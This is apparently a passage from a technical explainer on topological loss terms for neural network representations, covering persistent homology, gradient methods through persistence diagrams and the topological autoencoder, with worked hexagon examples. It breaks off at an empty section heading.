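# Topological Loss Terms for Neural Network Representations

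## Background: how the shape of a representation is measured and trained

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a vector, called the input's representation at that layer. The representations of a data set form a cloud of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. The cloud's shape may be several separate clumps, one connected piece, or a ring. Ordinary training controls this shape only indirectly. A topological loss is a term added to the training objective that measures the pieces, loops or voids in the cloud, or in a function the network computes, and rewards changes to them in a chosen direction.

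Researchers hope for better interpretability and robustness. If the groups and cycles in the data survive in the representation, a person should be able to find them there, and *Topological Autoencoders* (Moor, Horn and colleagues, 2020) gives better interpretability as a reason for preserving them. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Fay and colleagues that adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a model, collapse many small features of a language model's activations into fewer large ones. A network whose representations kept their shape might therefore be harder to mislead.

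### Autoencoders and the general objective

The simplest setting for these losses is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. An encoder g maps an input x to a code z = g(x), usually with far fewer coordinates, and a decoder h maps the code to a reconstruction h(z). The space of codes is called the latent space. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize a reconstruction loss, such as the average of ‖x − h(g(x))‖² over the data. If the middle layer were wide enough, the network could pass its input through unchanged, achieving zero loss without compressing anything. *Generative Models* (2026) gives two common safeguards, a small middle layer and a penalty that keeps most coordinates of the code near zero.

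Neither protection determines how the codes are arranged relative to one another. The reconstruction loss compares each input with its reconstruction and never compares two codes, so an encoder may cut a ring of data open into a line, or split one cluster into three, as long as the decoder can still reconstruct the inputs. *Nonlinear reduction strategies for data compression* (2025) contrasts autoencoders on this point with manifold-learning methods, which explicitly take the topology of the data into account.

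When an objective leaves too much open, the usual remedy is regularisation: the designer adds a second term that charges the network for some unwanted property. L2 regularisation, for example, adds λΣw², the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ, and so keeps the weights small. A topological term enters in the same way. Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026), in *Persistence-based topological optimization*, a survey of the field, write the general objective as

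L = L_data + λ · L_topo

Here L_data is the ordinary loss, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction loss or a classifier's error, and λ > 0 sets how much of it the designer will give up for a better shape. Practitioners often pick λ by cross-validation: they train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The difference from L2 lies in what the penalty depends on. L2 looks at the weights alone, whereas L_topo looks at what the network does with data. In the commonest arrangement the encoder maps a mini-batch of inputs to a set of codes, an algorithm computes a persistence diagram from the distances between those codes, and a formula turns the diagram into a single number. (The diagram is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can use that number.)

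### Persistent homology on six points

A finite set of points has no interesting shape until nearby points are connected. We choose a distance ε, connect every two points within ε of each other, and fill in every group whose members are all within ε of each other, so that three such points form a solid triangle and four form a solid tetrahedron. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε. Because any single choice of ε would be arbitrary, persistent homology increases ε from zero and records the scales at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death).

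Take six points at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, numbered 1 to 6 in order. The fifteen pairs of points have only three distinct distances between them. Six pairs are sides, at distance 1. Six are short diagonals between corners two steps apart, at distance √3 ≈ 1.73. Three are long diagonals between opposite corners, at distance 2. The complex can therefore change only at these three scales.

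| Scale ε | Edges | Solid triangles | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below √3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From √3 to just below 2 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and above | 15 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Below ε = 1 there are six components, each a single point. All six sides enter at ε = 1, but we can add them one at a time. Side 1–2 merges two components, leaving five. Sides 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6 each merge two more, until one component remains. Five H0 features have now died, all at scale 1. A path already connects the ends of side 6–1, so adding this side leaves the number of components unchanged and closes the ring, creating an H1 loop at scale 1. Carrière and colleagues explain the general rule on which the standard algorithm rests, which is that each edge, triangle or larger piece that enters the complex either creates a feature of its own dimension or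 destroys one of the dimension below.

Between 1 and √3 the ring stays open, because any three corners include a pair at least √3 apart and so no triangle can fill. At √3 the short diagonals appear and eight triangles fill: six thin ones, such as 1–2–3, and two large ones, 1–3–5 and 2–4–6.

Checking that these triangles fill the ring requires the definition of a hole. A cycle is a set of edges with no loose ends. A boundary is the rim of a set of triangles, where an edge shared by two of the triangles cancels. H1 counts the independent cycles that are not boundaries. In general, the homology group in dimension p is the quotient H_p = ker ∂_p / im ∂_{p+1}, where ∂ maps each piece to its rim. The triangles 1–2–3, 3–4–5, 5–6–1 and 1–3–5 have twelve edges between them, but 1–3, 3–5 and 5–1 each occur twice and cancel. The remaining six edges are the sides of the hexagon, so the ring is now a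 boundary and the loop dies at √3.

The eight triangles together form the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a void until ε = 2, when the long diagonals appear and the interior fills in. A void can form even though the points lie in a plane, because the complex is an abstract object and need not be flat. Losses that use only H0 and H1 do not detect the void.

The persistence diagram plots all these births and deaths as points, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. For the hexagon, H0 contributes (0, 1) five times and (0, ∞) once, for the component that never dies, and H1 contributes (1, √3) once. Losses normally leave out the infinite point, since every data set has one. A feature that dies soon after its birth lies close to the diagonal, where birth equals death, and analysts usually treat it as noise. The hexagon's loop has a lifetime of √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73.

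The birth depends heavily on how densely the points sample the shape. The hexagon's corners lie on a circle of radius 1. For the complete circle, the formula in *Exact multi-parameter persistent homology of time-series data* (2022) gives the loop a birth of 0 and a death of √3. Adding more points around the circle would therefore lower the birth towards 0 and leave the death at or near √3.

Papers define the scale differently. Carrière and colleagues join two points when their distance is at most 2t, which halves every value for the hexagon. The components then die at 0.5, and the loop lasts from 0.5 to about 0.87.

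### Component deaths and the minimum spanning tree

The five deaths in H0 are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges of least total length that connects all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by going through the edges from shortest to longest and accepting an edge only if its two ends are still unconnected. The growing Vietoris–Rips complex adds the same edges in the same order, and a component dies precisely when an edge connects two separate parts. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the edges Kruskal accepts are exactly the edges that kill a component, since Kruskal's partial tree and the complex have the same components after each edge. With n points there are always n − 1 such edges.

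Any five of the hexagon's six sides form a minimum spanning tree, and the algorithm's tie-breaking rule determines which side is left out. All five lengths are 1 in every case, so the diagram is well defined even though the tree is not unique. Methods that depend on which edges are in the tree, such as that of You and colleagues, must fix a rule for breaking ties.

H0 is good at finding clusters. You et al. construct a family of examples whose simplest useful member here is six points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 8, 9, 10. The spanning tree has four edges of length 1 and one edge of length 6, between 2 and 8. The death times are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the one long bar shows that the points form two groups at every scale from 1 up to 6. These death times are the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) also notes.

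H0 does not detect loops. If six points lie on a straight line, each one unit from the next, the five death times all equal 1, just as for the hexagon. A loss that uses only H0 diagrams therefore has the same value for both shapes. Their H1 diagrams differ because the line has no loop at any scale.

Death times also depend on the size of a point cloud, not just its shape. Nguyen and colleagues use the sum of the H0 death times, which is the total length of the spanning tree, to choose the layer at which to intervene in a language model. They don't train on this sum, but they prove two properties that matter for training. The sum stays the same when the whole cloud shifts, and it doubles when every distance doubles. It is 5 for the hexagon and 10 for a hexagon of side 2. A network could therefore lower such a sum by shrinking all its codes towards one point without changing their shape, and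 a loss that uses death times has to guard against this.

H0 is much faster to compute than H1. The time needed for the full calculation grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of pieces in the complex. H1 is slow because it needs triangles as well as edges, and a mini-batch of 100 points has 4,950 edges and 161,700 possible triangles. H0 needs only the edges, and Moor and colleagues give a worst-case running time that grows barely faster than the square of the batch size.

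### The distance between two diagrams

To use diagrams in a loss, or to say that one representation has kept the topology of another, one needs a distance between them. The bottleneck distance comes from pairing up the points of the two diagrams. Each point takes a partner in the other diagram or, if none suits it, goes to the nearest place on the diagonal, which amounts to treating the feature as noise. The cost of a pairing is the largest move it requires, where the size of a move is the larger of the change in birth and the change in death. The bottleneck distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing:

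d_b(D, D′) = inf over pairings η of sup over points x of ‖x − η(x)‖_∞

The hexagon and the six evenly spaced points on a line have identical H0 diagrams, so the distance between them in H0 is 0. In H1, the line has no point to match with the hexagon's point (1, √3), so we match that point to the diagonal. The distance is then half the point's lifetime, (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.37. If we instead compare the hexagon with a larger one of side 1.1, the H0 deaths move by 0.1 and the loop moves from (1, 1.73) to (1.1, 1.91), so the distance is 0.1 in H0 and about 0.17 in H1.

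Diagrams are usable in practice because they are stable, meaning that small movements of the points change the diagram only a little. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) prove a general form of this in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. If the points of two sets can be matched so that no distance between a pair of points differs by more than δ, then the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is at most δ. This is because points that all lie within ε of each other in one set must all lie within ε + δ of each other in the other, so every feature that lasts long enough has a counterpart whose birth and death differ by no more than δ. If each point moves by at most r, no distance changes by more than 2r, and neither does any birth or death. In the larger hexagon example, the greatest change in a distance is 0.2, for the long diagonals, and the diagrams differ by less than that.

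Stability limits the effect of moving all the points slightly, but a single misplaced point can still erase a loop. A seventh point at the centre of the hexagon lies at distance 1 from every corner, so at ε = 1 six solid triangles fill the ring at the moment it closes, and the loop has zero lifetime. Carrière and colleagues base a demonstration on the same weakness, using 100 points close to a circle and one outlier near the middle that badly disturbs the loop. Any loss that relies on H1 is sensitive to such outliers, which occur in mini-batches of real data.

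### Three aims for a topological loss

L_topo can be any formula that turns a diagram into a number. The losses in use differ more in purpose than in mathematics, and there are broadly three purposes.

Some losses match the topology of the input. Moor and colleagues do this for autoencoders with a loss that penalises codes whose persistent homology differs from that of the data in the mini-batch. If six inputs formed a hexagon and the encoder laid their codes out on a line, a loss that included H1 would penalise the missing loop. A standard formula is half the squared distance between the two diagrams, ½ · FG₂(D, D′)². FG₂ works like the bottleneck distance, but it takes the square root of the sum of all the squared moves instead of only the largest move, so every feature contributes to the training signal.

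Other losses impose a shape the designer chooses, called a topological prior. Someone who models a daily rhythm may want the codes to form a circle, regardless of the distances in the raw data, and can use a loss that decreases as the lifetime of one loop increases. Carrière and colleagues also class matching the input as a prior, but it is useful to keep the two separate because a designer who chooses the target instead of taking it from the data can be wrong about the data.

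The third purpose is to remove complexity. A common formula for this is total persistence, ½Σ(d − b)² over the finite points (b, d) of the diagram, which reaches zero only when no such points remain. The hexagon's loop contributes about 0.27. Reversing the sign makes features more prominent, which is useful to a designer who wants a loop. A gentler version penalizes only features whose lifetime is below some threshold η. With η = 0.5, it would penalize smaller wrinkles but not the hexagon's loop, whose lifetime is 0.73.

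Losses that remove complexity often apply to a function instead of a cloud of codes. For a classifier, points enter the complex in order of the score the network assigns them, and distance only determines which points are neighbours. The diagram then describes the decision boundary, including any small islands around a few stray training examples, and the loss penalizes those islands.

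## How a training signal passes through persistent homology

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The persistent homology algorithm sorts edges and triangles by scale, pairs each one that creates a feature with the one that destroys it, and returns a list of numbers. Sorting and pairing have no derivative, but every number in the list is a distance between two points, so the loss can be differentiated through those distances.

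### Each diagram entry is one distance

Suppose an encoder has placed six codes z₁ to z₆ at the corners of the hexagon from the previous section, and move the corners very slightly so that all fifteen distances differ. The loop is born when the last side enters, so its birth is the length of the longest side, say 1–2. It dies as soon as one of the two large triangles, 1–3–5 or 2–4–6, has all its edges. Say that 1–3–5 fills first and that 3–5 is its longest edge. Then

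b = ‖z₁ − z₂‖ and d = ‖z₃ − z₅‖

These formulas hold exactly as long as the order of the distances stays the same. The gradient of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ with respect to zᵢ is (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, a unit vector pointing from zⱼ towards zᵢ. The chain rule carries the gradient from the codes back to the encoder's weights, as with any other loss. If the loss is −½(d − b)², which falls as the loop's lifetime grows, its derivative is about −0.73 with respect to d and +0.73 with respect to b. A gradient step therefore pushes corners 3 and 5 apart and draws corners 1 and 2 together.

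Moor and colleagues assume that all distances in a mini-batch are distinct, so that a small enough movement leaves the order and the pairing unchanged and the derivative exists. If two distances tie, a tiny perturbation separates them. Carrière and colleagues prove more generally that the diagram is differentiable at any parameter setting around which the order stays constant, which is true of almost every setting. They also address the fact that a diagram is an unordered list rather than a vector. The chain rule gives the same gradient however the software orders the points, so a program can treat the diagram as an ordinary array.

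The order changes during training. As side 1–2 shrinks, another side, say 4–5, becomes the longest, and then b = ‖z₄ − z₅‖. The two lengths are equal at that moment, so b does not jump, but its gradient switches abruptly from one pair of corners to another. When the points are near a regular hexagon, b is the largest of the six side lengths, and it has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest, much as |x| has a kink at zero. The regular hexagon is at such a kink, since all six sides are tied.

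A more serious limitation is that a loss can have zero gradient when the feature it rewards is absent. Six evenly spaced points on a line have an empty H1 diagram, and it stays empty when the points move a little, so a loss that rewards loops has zero gradient. A loss equal to the distance between this diagram and the hexagon's has the same problem. It is positive because the loop is missing, but no small movement of the codes reduces it. Carrière and colleagues list the creation of new topology as an open problem, and suggest that this may be why these methods have been better at removing features than at producing them.

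### What the convergence theorem covers

At a kink there is no single gradient, so the algorithm uses a subgradient, which is any weighted average of the gradients found just around the kink. Training then follows the rule

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γₖ(gₖ + ζₖ)

where θₖ stands for the parameters at step k, γₖ for the step size, gₖ for a subgradient and ζₖ for random noise. Carrière and colleagues apply a general theorem of Davis, Drusvyatskiy, Kakade and Lee to this procedure. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with γₖ = 1/k. The parameters must stay bounded, and the noise must average zero and have controlled variance, given everything that came before. Under these conditions, and for the usual topological losses, the value of the loss converges with probability 1, and any point on which the parameters settle is critical, meaning that zero is one of its subgradients.

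This guarantee is modest because a critical point can be a saddle or a poor local minimum, and the theorem gives no convergence rate, so training could take arbitrarily long to reach one. In their own tests, Carrière and colleagues multiply the step size by a constant between 0.7 and 1 at every step, and no schedule of that form satisfies both of the theorem's requirements on step sizes.

### Why so few points move

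In the hexagon example, the gradient moves corners 1, 2, 3 and 5 but not 4 and 6. The loop's lifetime depends on two distances, which have at most four endpoints. This is tolerable with six points, but the gradient still moves only four when there are a thousand points around a ring.

The few moves can also conflict. In the regular hexagon, triangles 1–3–5 and 2–4–6 both fill at √3. Lengthening edge 3–5 delays the first, but the second still fills at √3 and kills the loop, so the loop lasts no longer than before. Training therefore has to alternate between competing edges, moving a few points at a time.

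Sparsity is much less of a problem for H0. Every point is an endpoint of at least one edge of the minimum spanning tree, so a loss that uses all the death times can send a signal to every code in the batch. Sparsity mainly affects losses on loops and voids, or losses that use only a few selected features.

### Four remedies

Carrière and colleagues describe four ways to get more out of each step, and call the unmodified method vanilla gradient descent.

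Stratified gradient descent accounts for nearby kinks by collecting the vanilla gradients from neighbouring regions, each with its own order of distances. It then follows the shortest weighted average of these gradients. If the loss is the birth of the hexagon's loop, vanilla descent at the regular hexagon picks one of the six tied sides and moves two corners, whereas the stratified gradient balances all six sides and moves every corner equally towards the centre. The method also has a stronger guarantee: it reaches a point near which some average of the gradients is almost zero, in a number of steps that can be bounded in advance, though the guarantee doesn't cover how good that point is.

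The big-step method starts with a feature and a target value, such as a loop whose death should be raised to 1.9. It finds the other triangles that would kill the loop before its death reached 1.9, and moves their values to 1.9 as well. For the hexagon, it would move 1–3–5 and 2–4–6 in the same step. When several features have different target values for the same triangle or edge, a heuristic picks the one that requires the largest change.

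Averaging over subsamples is simpler. The program draws several small subsets of the points, computes a gradient on each and takes the mean. More points then receive a signal, and each diagram takes little computation.

The remaining remedy spreads the sparse gradient through space. Carrière, Theveneau and Lacombe (2024), in *Diffeomorphic interpolation for efficient persistence-based topological optimization*, build a smooth field of arrows that agrees with the gradient at the few points where it is nonzero:

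v(z) = Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²) αᵢ

The sum runs over the anchors, the few points that have a gradient of their own. The bandwidth σ sets how far each anchor's influence reaches, and the vectors αᵢ solve a linear system that makes v(zᵢ) equal the gradient at zᵢ. Every point in the cloud then moves along −v, including those with no gradient of their own.

The loss changes at the rate −Σ⟨∇Lᵢ, v(zᵢ)⟩, where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient at point i. Points without a gradient contribute nothing to this sum, and v equals the gradient at the anchors, so the rate is −‖∇L‖². The loss therefore still falls, at exactly the same rate as in vanilla gradient descent. Moving the extra points brings no additional progress in a very small step. It helps in later steps, because the neighbours that would have become the next critical points have already moved.

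### What the remedies cost

The survey by Carrière and colleagues compares the methods on two small problems. The first is to make the loop more prominent in the circle with an outlier from the previous section. The second is to train an autoencoder to map two nested circles, embedded in nine dimensions, to a plane without losing either loop.

| Method | 101 points, 20 steps | Autoencoder, 100 steps |
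|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.55 s | 3.39 s |
| Stratified | 4.55 s | 4.54 s |
| Diffeomorphic | 0.64 s | 1.89 s |
| Big-step | 62.1 s | 776.5 s |

On the 101 points, big-step descent was by far the most effective method per step, and came close to the best possible arrangement in fewer than ten steps. But the survey compares the methods after equal numbers of steps, and ten big steps take about 31 seconds, enough time for more than 1,100 vanilla steps. The stratified gradient still moved only a few points and brought little benefit.

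In the autoencoder test, 900 rounds of ordinary training had already given the codes a fairly good shape before the topological loss was added. Vanilla and stratified descent hardly improved that shape. Big-step and diffeomorphic descent reached the lowest topological losses, and diffeomorphic descent was about 400 times faster.

Sparsity matters most on large point clouds. Carrière and colleagues tried to enlarge the cavity of the Stanford bunny, a standard three-dimensional scan of 35,947 points, using subsamples of 100 points. Each step of vanilla gradient descent moved about four points, so 200 steps moved at most about 800, or 2% of the bunny, and the shape did not visibly change. Averaging over ten subsamples moved about 40 points per step, but the shape still did not visibly change. Diffeomorphic descent did enlarge the cavity. Combining it with averaging lowered the loss most per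 step, but each step then took about ten times as long.

Solving the linear system for the αᵢ can become the bottleneck when there are many anchors. *Towards Scalable Persistence-Based Topological Optimization* (Bendahi, Duplessis and Fickinger, 2026) replaces it with a weighted average of the anchors' gradients, with weights that add up to 1 and are larger for nearer anchors. This takes less computation and does not amplify noise in the gradients. However, the average does not exactly match the gradients at the anchors, so the one-line proof that the loss falls no longer applies. Points far from every anchor also drift in some average direction, whereas the original field fades to zero there. In tests in two and three dimensions, the new method ran faster and reached better losses than its competitors, but the result depended strongly on σ.

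Bendahi and colleagues also change how the subsample is chosen. Their program projects the cloud onto a random line, sorts the points along it and takes points at evenly spaced ranks. They say this corrects uniform sampling's bias towards dense regions, and illustrate it with two clusters that hold 85% and 15% of the points. But evenly spaced ranks still sample each cluster in proportion to its size. In a sample of 50, both methods take seven or eight points from the small cluster on average. When the line separates the clusters, the new method keeps that number nearly constant from one step to the next, so it reduces the variance more than the bias.

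### Reshaping an encoder that is already trained

Because the field v is defined everywhere in the latent space, it can be applied to codes that were not used to compute it. The 2024 paper by Carrière and colleagues uses this to reshape the latent space of a trained autoencoder whose weights are inaccessible. The program computes codes for some data, runs the topological optimisation on them and stores the sequence of fields. For new inputs, it computes codes with the old encoder and moves them along the stored fields, which takes time proportional to the number of new points. Vanilla optimisation would have to start again. A user can also pick a point in the reshaped latent space, follow the fields backwards to the original space and decode the result.

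A smooth reversible map cannot change the topology of the space it acts on. It can widen an existing ring. It can also bend a line of codes until the ends almost meet. The persistence diagram will then show a loop, but the ends remain separate, and nearby codes on opposite sides of the gap may decode to quite different inputs. If the encoder has cut a ring open, only retraining the encoder can close it properly.

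### How well a mini-batch stands in for the data

In training, the diagram nearly always comes from a mini-batch. Moor and colleagues justify this with a bound. Let d_b be the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of the full data and the batch, and let d_H be the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which for a batch is the distance from the worst-covered data point to its nearest batch member. Their theorem reads

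P(d_b > ε) ≤ P(d_H > 2ε)

The factor of 2 is on the wrong side. If each data point is paired with its nearest batch member, which is at most d_H away, the distance between two data points differs from the distance between their partners by at most 2d_H. The stability theorem of Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, which allows several points to share a partner, then gives d_b ≤ 2d_H. A diagram error above ε therefore requires d_H > ε/2, so P(d_b > ε) ≤ P(d_H > ε/2).

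The printed version fails for the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line when a batch is two of them drawn at random. The full data have death times 1 and 1. The batch {0, 2} has the single death time 2, so d_b = 1, and d_H = 1 because the missing point lies 1 away from the batch. For the other two batches, {0, 1} and {1, 2}, d_b is ½ and d_H is again 1. With ε = 0.6, the left side is 1/3, since d_b exceeds 0.6 for only one of the three batches. The right side is the probability that d_H exceeds 1.2, which is 0.

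With the correction, the batch's diagram still approaches the full one as the batch grows to include all the data, but guaranteeing a given error takes a larger batch. For an error of at most ε, every data point must lie within ε/2 of the batch, instead of 2ε. Covering d-dimensional data at a quarter of the radius takes roughly 4^d times as many points, which is about a million times as many for d = 10. A batch of a hundred images from a set of tens of thousands is far too small for either bound to guarantee a small error. A loss that compares a batch of inputs with the codes of the same batch is partly protected because both point clouds are thinned in the same way, but a loss with a fixed target diagram lacks this protection.

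A batch may give a misleading gradient even when its diagram is accurate. Carrière and colleagues point out that a pair of points that is critical in a subsample is unlikely to be critical in the full cloud. On a densely sampled ring, for example, the widest gap between neighbours sets the birth of the loop. The widest gap in a subsample usually contains points from the full data, so the gradient closes a gap that the full data do not have.

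This also affects the convergence theorem, which requires noise that averages to zero. The batch gradient, averaged over all possible batches, is the gradient of the average batch loss, which is a different function from the loss on the full data. The theorem can apply to training on batches, but it then guarantees a critical point of the average batch loss.

### Principal persistence measures

One way out is to stop treating small samples as approximations. Wong, Lee and Yan (2025), in *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers*, take a great many tiny samples, compute one diagram for each, and use the resulting collection as the description of the cloud. They build on a theorem of Gómez and Mémoli, by which a sample of exactly 2q + 2 points has at most one feature in dimension q. For loops, q is 1 and each sample has four points. For each point, find the distances to the farthest and the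 second-farthest member of the sample. Then

birth = the largest of the second-farthest distances

death = the smallest of the farthest distances

and a loop exists only if the birth comes before the death. For the corners of a unit square, every farthest distance is √2 and every second-farthest distance is 1, so the loop is (1, √2). There is no complex to build and nothing to reduce, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of samples at once. The collection of results is the principal persistence measure.

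The measure records different information from the ordinary diagram, rather than approximating it with less computation. Of the fifteen ways to choose four different corners of the hexagon, only three have a loop: the rectangles, such as 1–2–4–5. Each of those loops is born at √3 and dies at 2, whereas the hexagon's own loop runs from 1 to √3. In dimension 0, each sample is a pair of points and its death time is the distance between them, so the measure is the distribution of pairwise distances. It does not use the spanning tree, which made H0 good at finding clusters.

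Wong and colleagues compare two clouds using the maximum mean discrepancy, which avoids the slow matching of points between diagrams. It compares the average similarity within each collection with the average similarity between the two. Two features with lifetimes ℓ and ℓ′ have similarity ℓℓ′ exp(−r²/2σ), where r is the distance between them in a plot of birth against lifetime, so short-lived features contribute little. Wong and colleagues prove that the gradient of the resulting loss is continuous if the data have a smooth density, the networks are smooth and the measure is not trivial. Averaging over a smooth density removes the jumps in the gradient. The proof does not cover networks with ReLU units, which are not smooth, and in practice the average is taken over a finite number of samples.

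Wong and colleagues timed 100 gradient steps that fitted random points to a circle. With 1,024 points, the new loss took 1.0 second using 2,048 samples per step, while a loss based on full persistence diagrams took 656 seconds. With 128 points, the times were 0.98 and 1.99 seconds. The new loss also brought the full H1 diagram much closer to the target's, though the distance rose at first.

The larger experiments use generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator maps real and generated images to codes. The added term compares the principal persistence measures of the two sets of codes. With this term, a standard measure of the gap between real and generated images fell from 0.72 to 0.58 on small face images from the CelebA data set, and from 0.73 to 0.56 on anime faces.

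The discriminator's codes also became far more useful for classification. Wong and colleagues froze the discriminator and trained a small classifier on its codes for only 200 labelled images. The table compares this classifier's accuracy on three data sets of small greyscale images with that of a classifier trained directly on the labelled images.

| Data set | Direct training | Codes, no topological term | Codes, with topological term |
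|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 67.2% | 62.7% | 76.8% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 75.8% |
| MNIST (digits) | 80.5% | 71.1% | 96.6% |

These figures average the best test-set accuracy from each of ten runs. Reporting the best accuracy inflates every column somewhat, but not enough to explain gains of 14 to 28 points over the unregularised codes. The added term combines dimensions 0 and 1, and the dimension 0 part only matches pairwise distances, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the loops in dimension 1.

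### Directional Sign Loss

A cheaper substitute drops persistent homology altogether. Dam, Agarwal and Gopalakrishnan (2025), in *Directional Sign Loss*, work with data on a grid, such as a time series or an image, and penalise a reconstruction Y that rises where the input X falls. For each pair of neighbouring grid entries, with differences ΔX and ΔY, the loss adds

|tanh(s·ΔX) − tanh(s·ΔY)| / 2

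For a large s, tanh is close to the sign function, so the sum approximately counts the places where one array rises and the other falls. These mismatches occur around peaks and troughs that are missing from the reconstruction or appear only there. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the grid, whereas computing and comparing persistence diagrams scales with the cube of that size, according to Dam and colleagues.

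Whether the substitute tracks persistence depends on the data. On synthetic waves, adding it to the squared error cut the distance between the diagrams of input and reconstruction from 0.70 to 0.43. On minute-by-minute share prices, the distance rose from 0.70 to 0.80. On images, it fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the compressed images took up 7.3 bits per pixel instead of 0.36, and the extra bits could explain the improvement by themselves. In simulations of shallow water, using the substitute alone gave the lowest distance but also the worst squared error and visible block patterns.

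For the shape of representations the loss has the same limitation as an ordinary reconstruction loss: it places no constraint on the codes themselves.

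## The topological autoencoder

The topological autoencoder of Moor and colleagues constrains the codes using distances between inputs. It uses persistent homology to select certain pairs of inputs, and for each pair, the distance between the two codes should equal the distance between the two inputs.

### One training step

The network is an ordinary autoencoder. For a mini-batch of m inputs, a training step runs as follows.

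1. The program computes the matrix A^X of distances between all pairs of inputs. Moor and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which for images means comparing them pixel by pixel.
2. The encoder turns each input into a code, and the program computes the matrix A^Z of distances between the codes.
3. The program finds the minimum spanning tree of the inputs and, separately, that of the codes. Their edge sets are π^X and π^Z. Each has m − 1 edges, whose lengths are the H0 death times.
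4. For every edge in either tree, the program compares the distance between the two inputs with the distance between their codes.

The comparison gives one term for each tree:

L_X→Z = ½ Σ (A^X_ij − A^Z_ij)², summed over the edges (i, j) in π^X

L_Z→X = ½ Σ (A^Z_ij − A^X_ij)², summed over the edges (i, j) in π^Z

The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus λ/m times the sum of the input-tree term L_X→Z and the latent-tree term L_Z→X. An edge that belongs to both trees counts twice.

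The distances between inputs are constants, so training can only move the codes. For each tree edge, the gradient pulls the two codes together if they are farther apart than their inputs and pushes them apart if they are closer, in proportion to the difference. The target distances are absolute, so the network cannot lower this loss by shrinking all its codes towards one point, as it could if the loss were just the sum of death times.

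These steps don't depend on the encoder's design. The tutorial *Autoencoders with geometrical–topological losses*, from the software library pytorch-topological, wraps the loss around any existing model that can return its codes. Moor and colleagues also sketch versions for a linear projection and for variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution.

### Why the loss uses both trees

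A simpler loss would compare the two lists of death times and ignore which points produced them. Moor and colleagues reject this option with the example of a triangle whose corners the encoder has swapped. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 are 3 apart, inputs 2 and 3 are 4 apart, and inputs 1 and 3 are 5 apart. The encoder preserves the triangle's exact shape but swaps points 1 and 2. Both spanning trees have edges of length 3 and 4, so the diagrams agree and a loss on diagrams is zero, although point 3 is now closer to point 1 than to point 2. Moor and colleagues' loss is 1 before division by m. Edge 2–3 of the input tree has length 4 in the data and 5 among the codes, edge 1–3 of the latent tree has length 5 in the data and 4 among the codes, and each mismatch adds ½ to the loss.

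Another option is to compare only the edges that the two trees share, but this would provide little gradient early in training because an untrained encoder places its codes almost at random. An edge of the input tree then has a probability of 2/m of also being in the latent tree, so the expected number of shared edges is 2(m − 1)/m, just under two for any large batch. (Moor and colleagues give the number as one, which slightly overstates the problem.) Training would start with a gradient on about four codes. The union of the trees includes at least m − 1 edges and provides a gradient for every code from the first step.

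The input-tree term keeps neighbours close together, and the latent-tree term keeps distant points from being placed together. The hexagon from the first section shows why both are necessary. If side 6–1 is lengthened to 1.05 and the other five sides stay at 1, those five form the only minimum spanning tree. An encoder could then put corners 1, 3 and 5 at position 0 on a line and corners 2, 4 and 6 at position 1. Every edge of the input tree would still have length 1, so the input-tree term would be zero, even though the encoder has collapsed six points into two. The latent tree would have four edges of length 0, each between corners that are about √3 apart in the data, so the latent-tree term would be about ½ · 4 · 3 = 6.

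The method extends in principle to loops (H1), since their births and deaths are also distances between two points. Moor and colleagues kept only H0 because adding H1 merely slowed training in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

### A hexagon laid out as a line

Because of that choice, the loss can be zero even when the encoder destroys a loop. Suppose the encoder places the six corners in order along a line, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The input and latent trees both consist of sides 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, all of length 1 in both spaces, so both terms are zero. Yet the data have a loop, born at 1.05 and filled at about √3, and the codes have none. The neighbouring corners 6 and 1 were 1.05 apart and are now 5 apart, but the loss does not include their edge because it is in neither tree.

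The line is one of many layouts with zero loss. Any chain of unit links, such as an S-shape, has zero loss as long as codes that are not neighbours on the chain stay more than 1 apart. The original hexagon also has zero loss, and it fits into a two-dimensional latent space without distortion. Only the reconstruction loss distinguishes between these layouts. Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025) proved in *Topological Autoencoders++* that zero loss guarantees identical H0 diagrams, but H0 does not record the ring.

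Random mini-batches soften this limit considerably. The example works because the batch contains the whole data set. If corner 3 is left out, the input tree of the remaining five points has to use side 6–1. The input-tree term then compares 1.05 with 5 and is about 7.8. The same happens if corner 2, 4 or 5 is missing, so the loss penalises the line heavily for four of the six possible batches of five points.

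For a ring with many points, a cut goes undetected in a batch only if it falls in the widest gap between the batch's points. With 28 points drawn evenly at random, this happens in about 14% of batches. With two points per batch, each tree is the single edge between them, and the loss reduces to matching every distance in the data. Matching distances in small batches thus discourages the encoder from cutting a ring, although the loss never measures a loop. This effect weakens as the batch grows.

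### The SPHERES experiment

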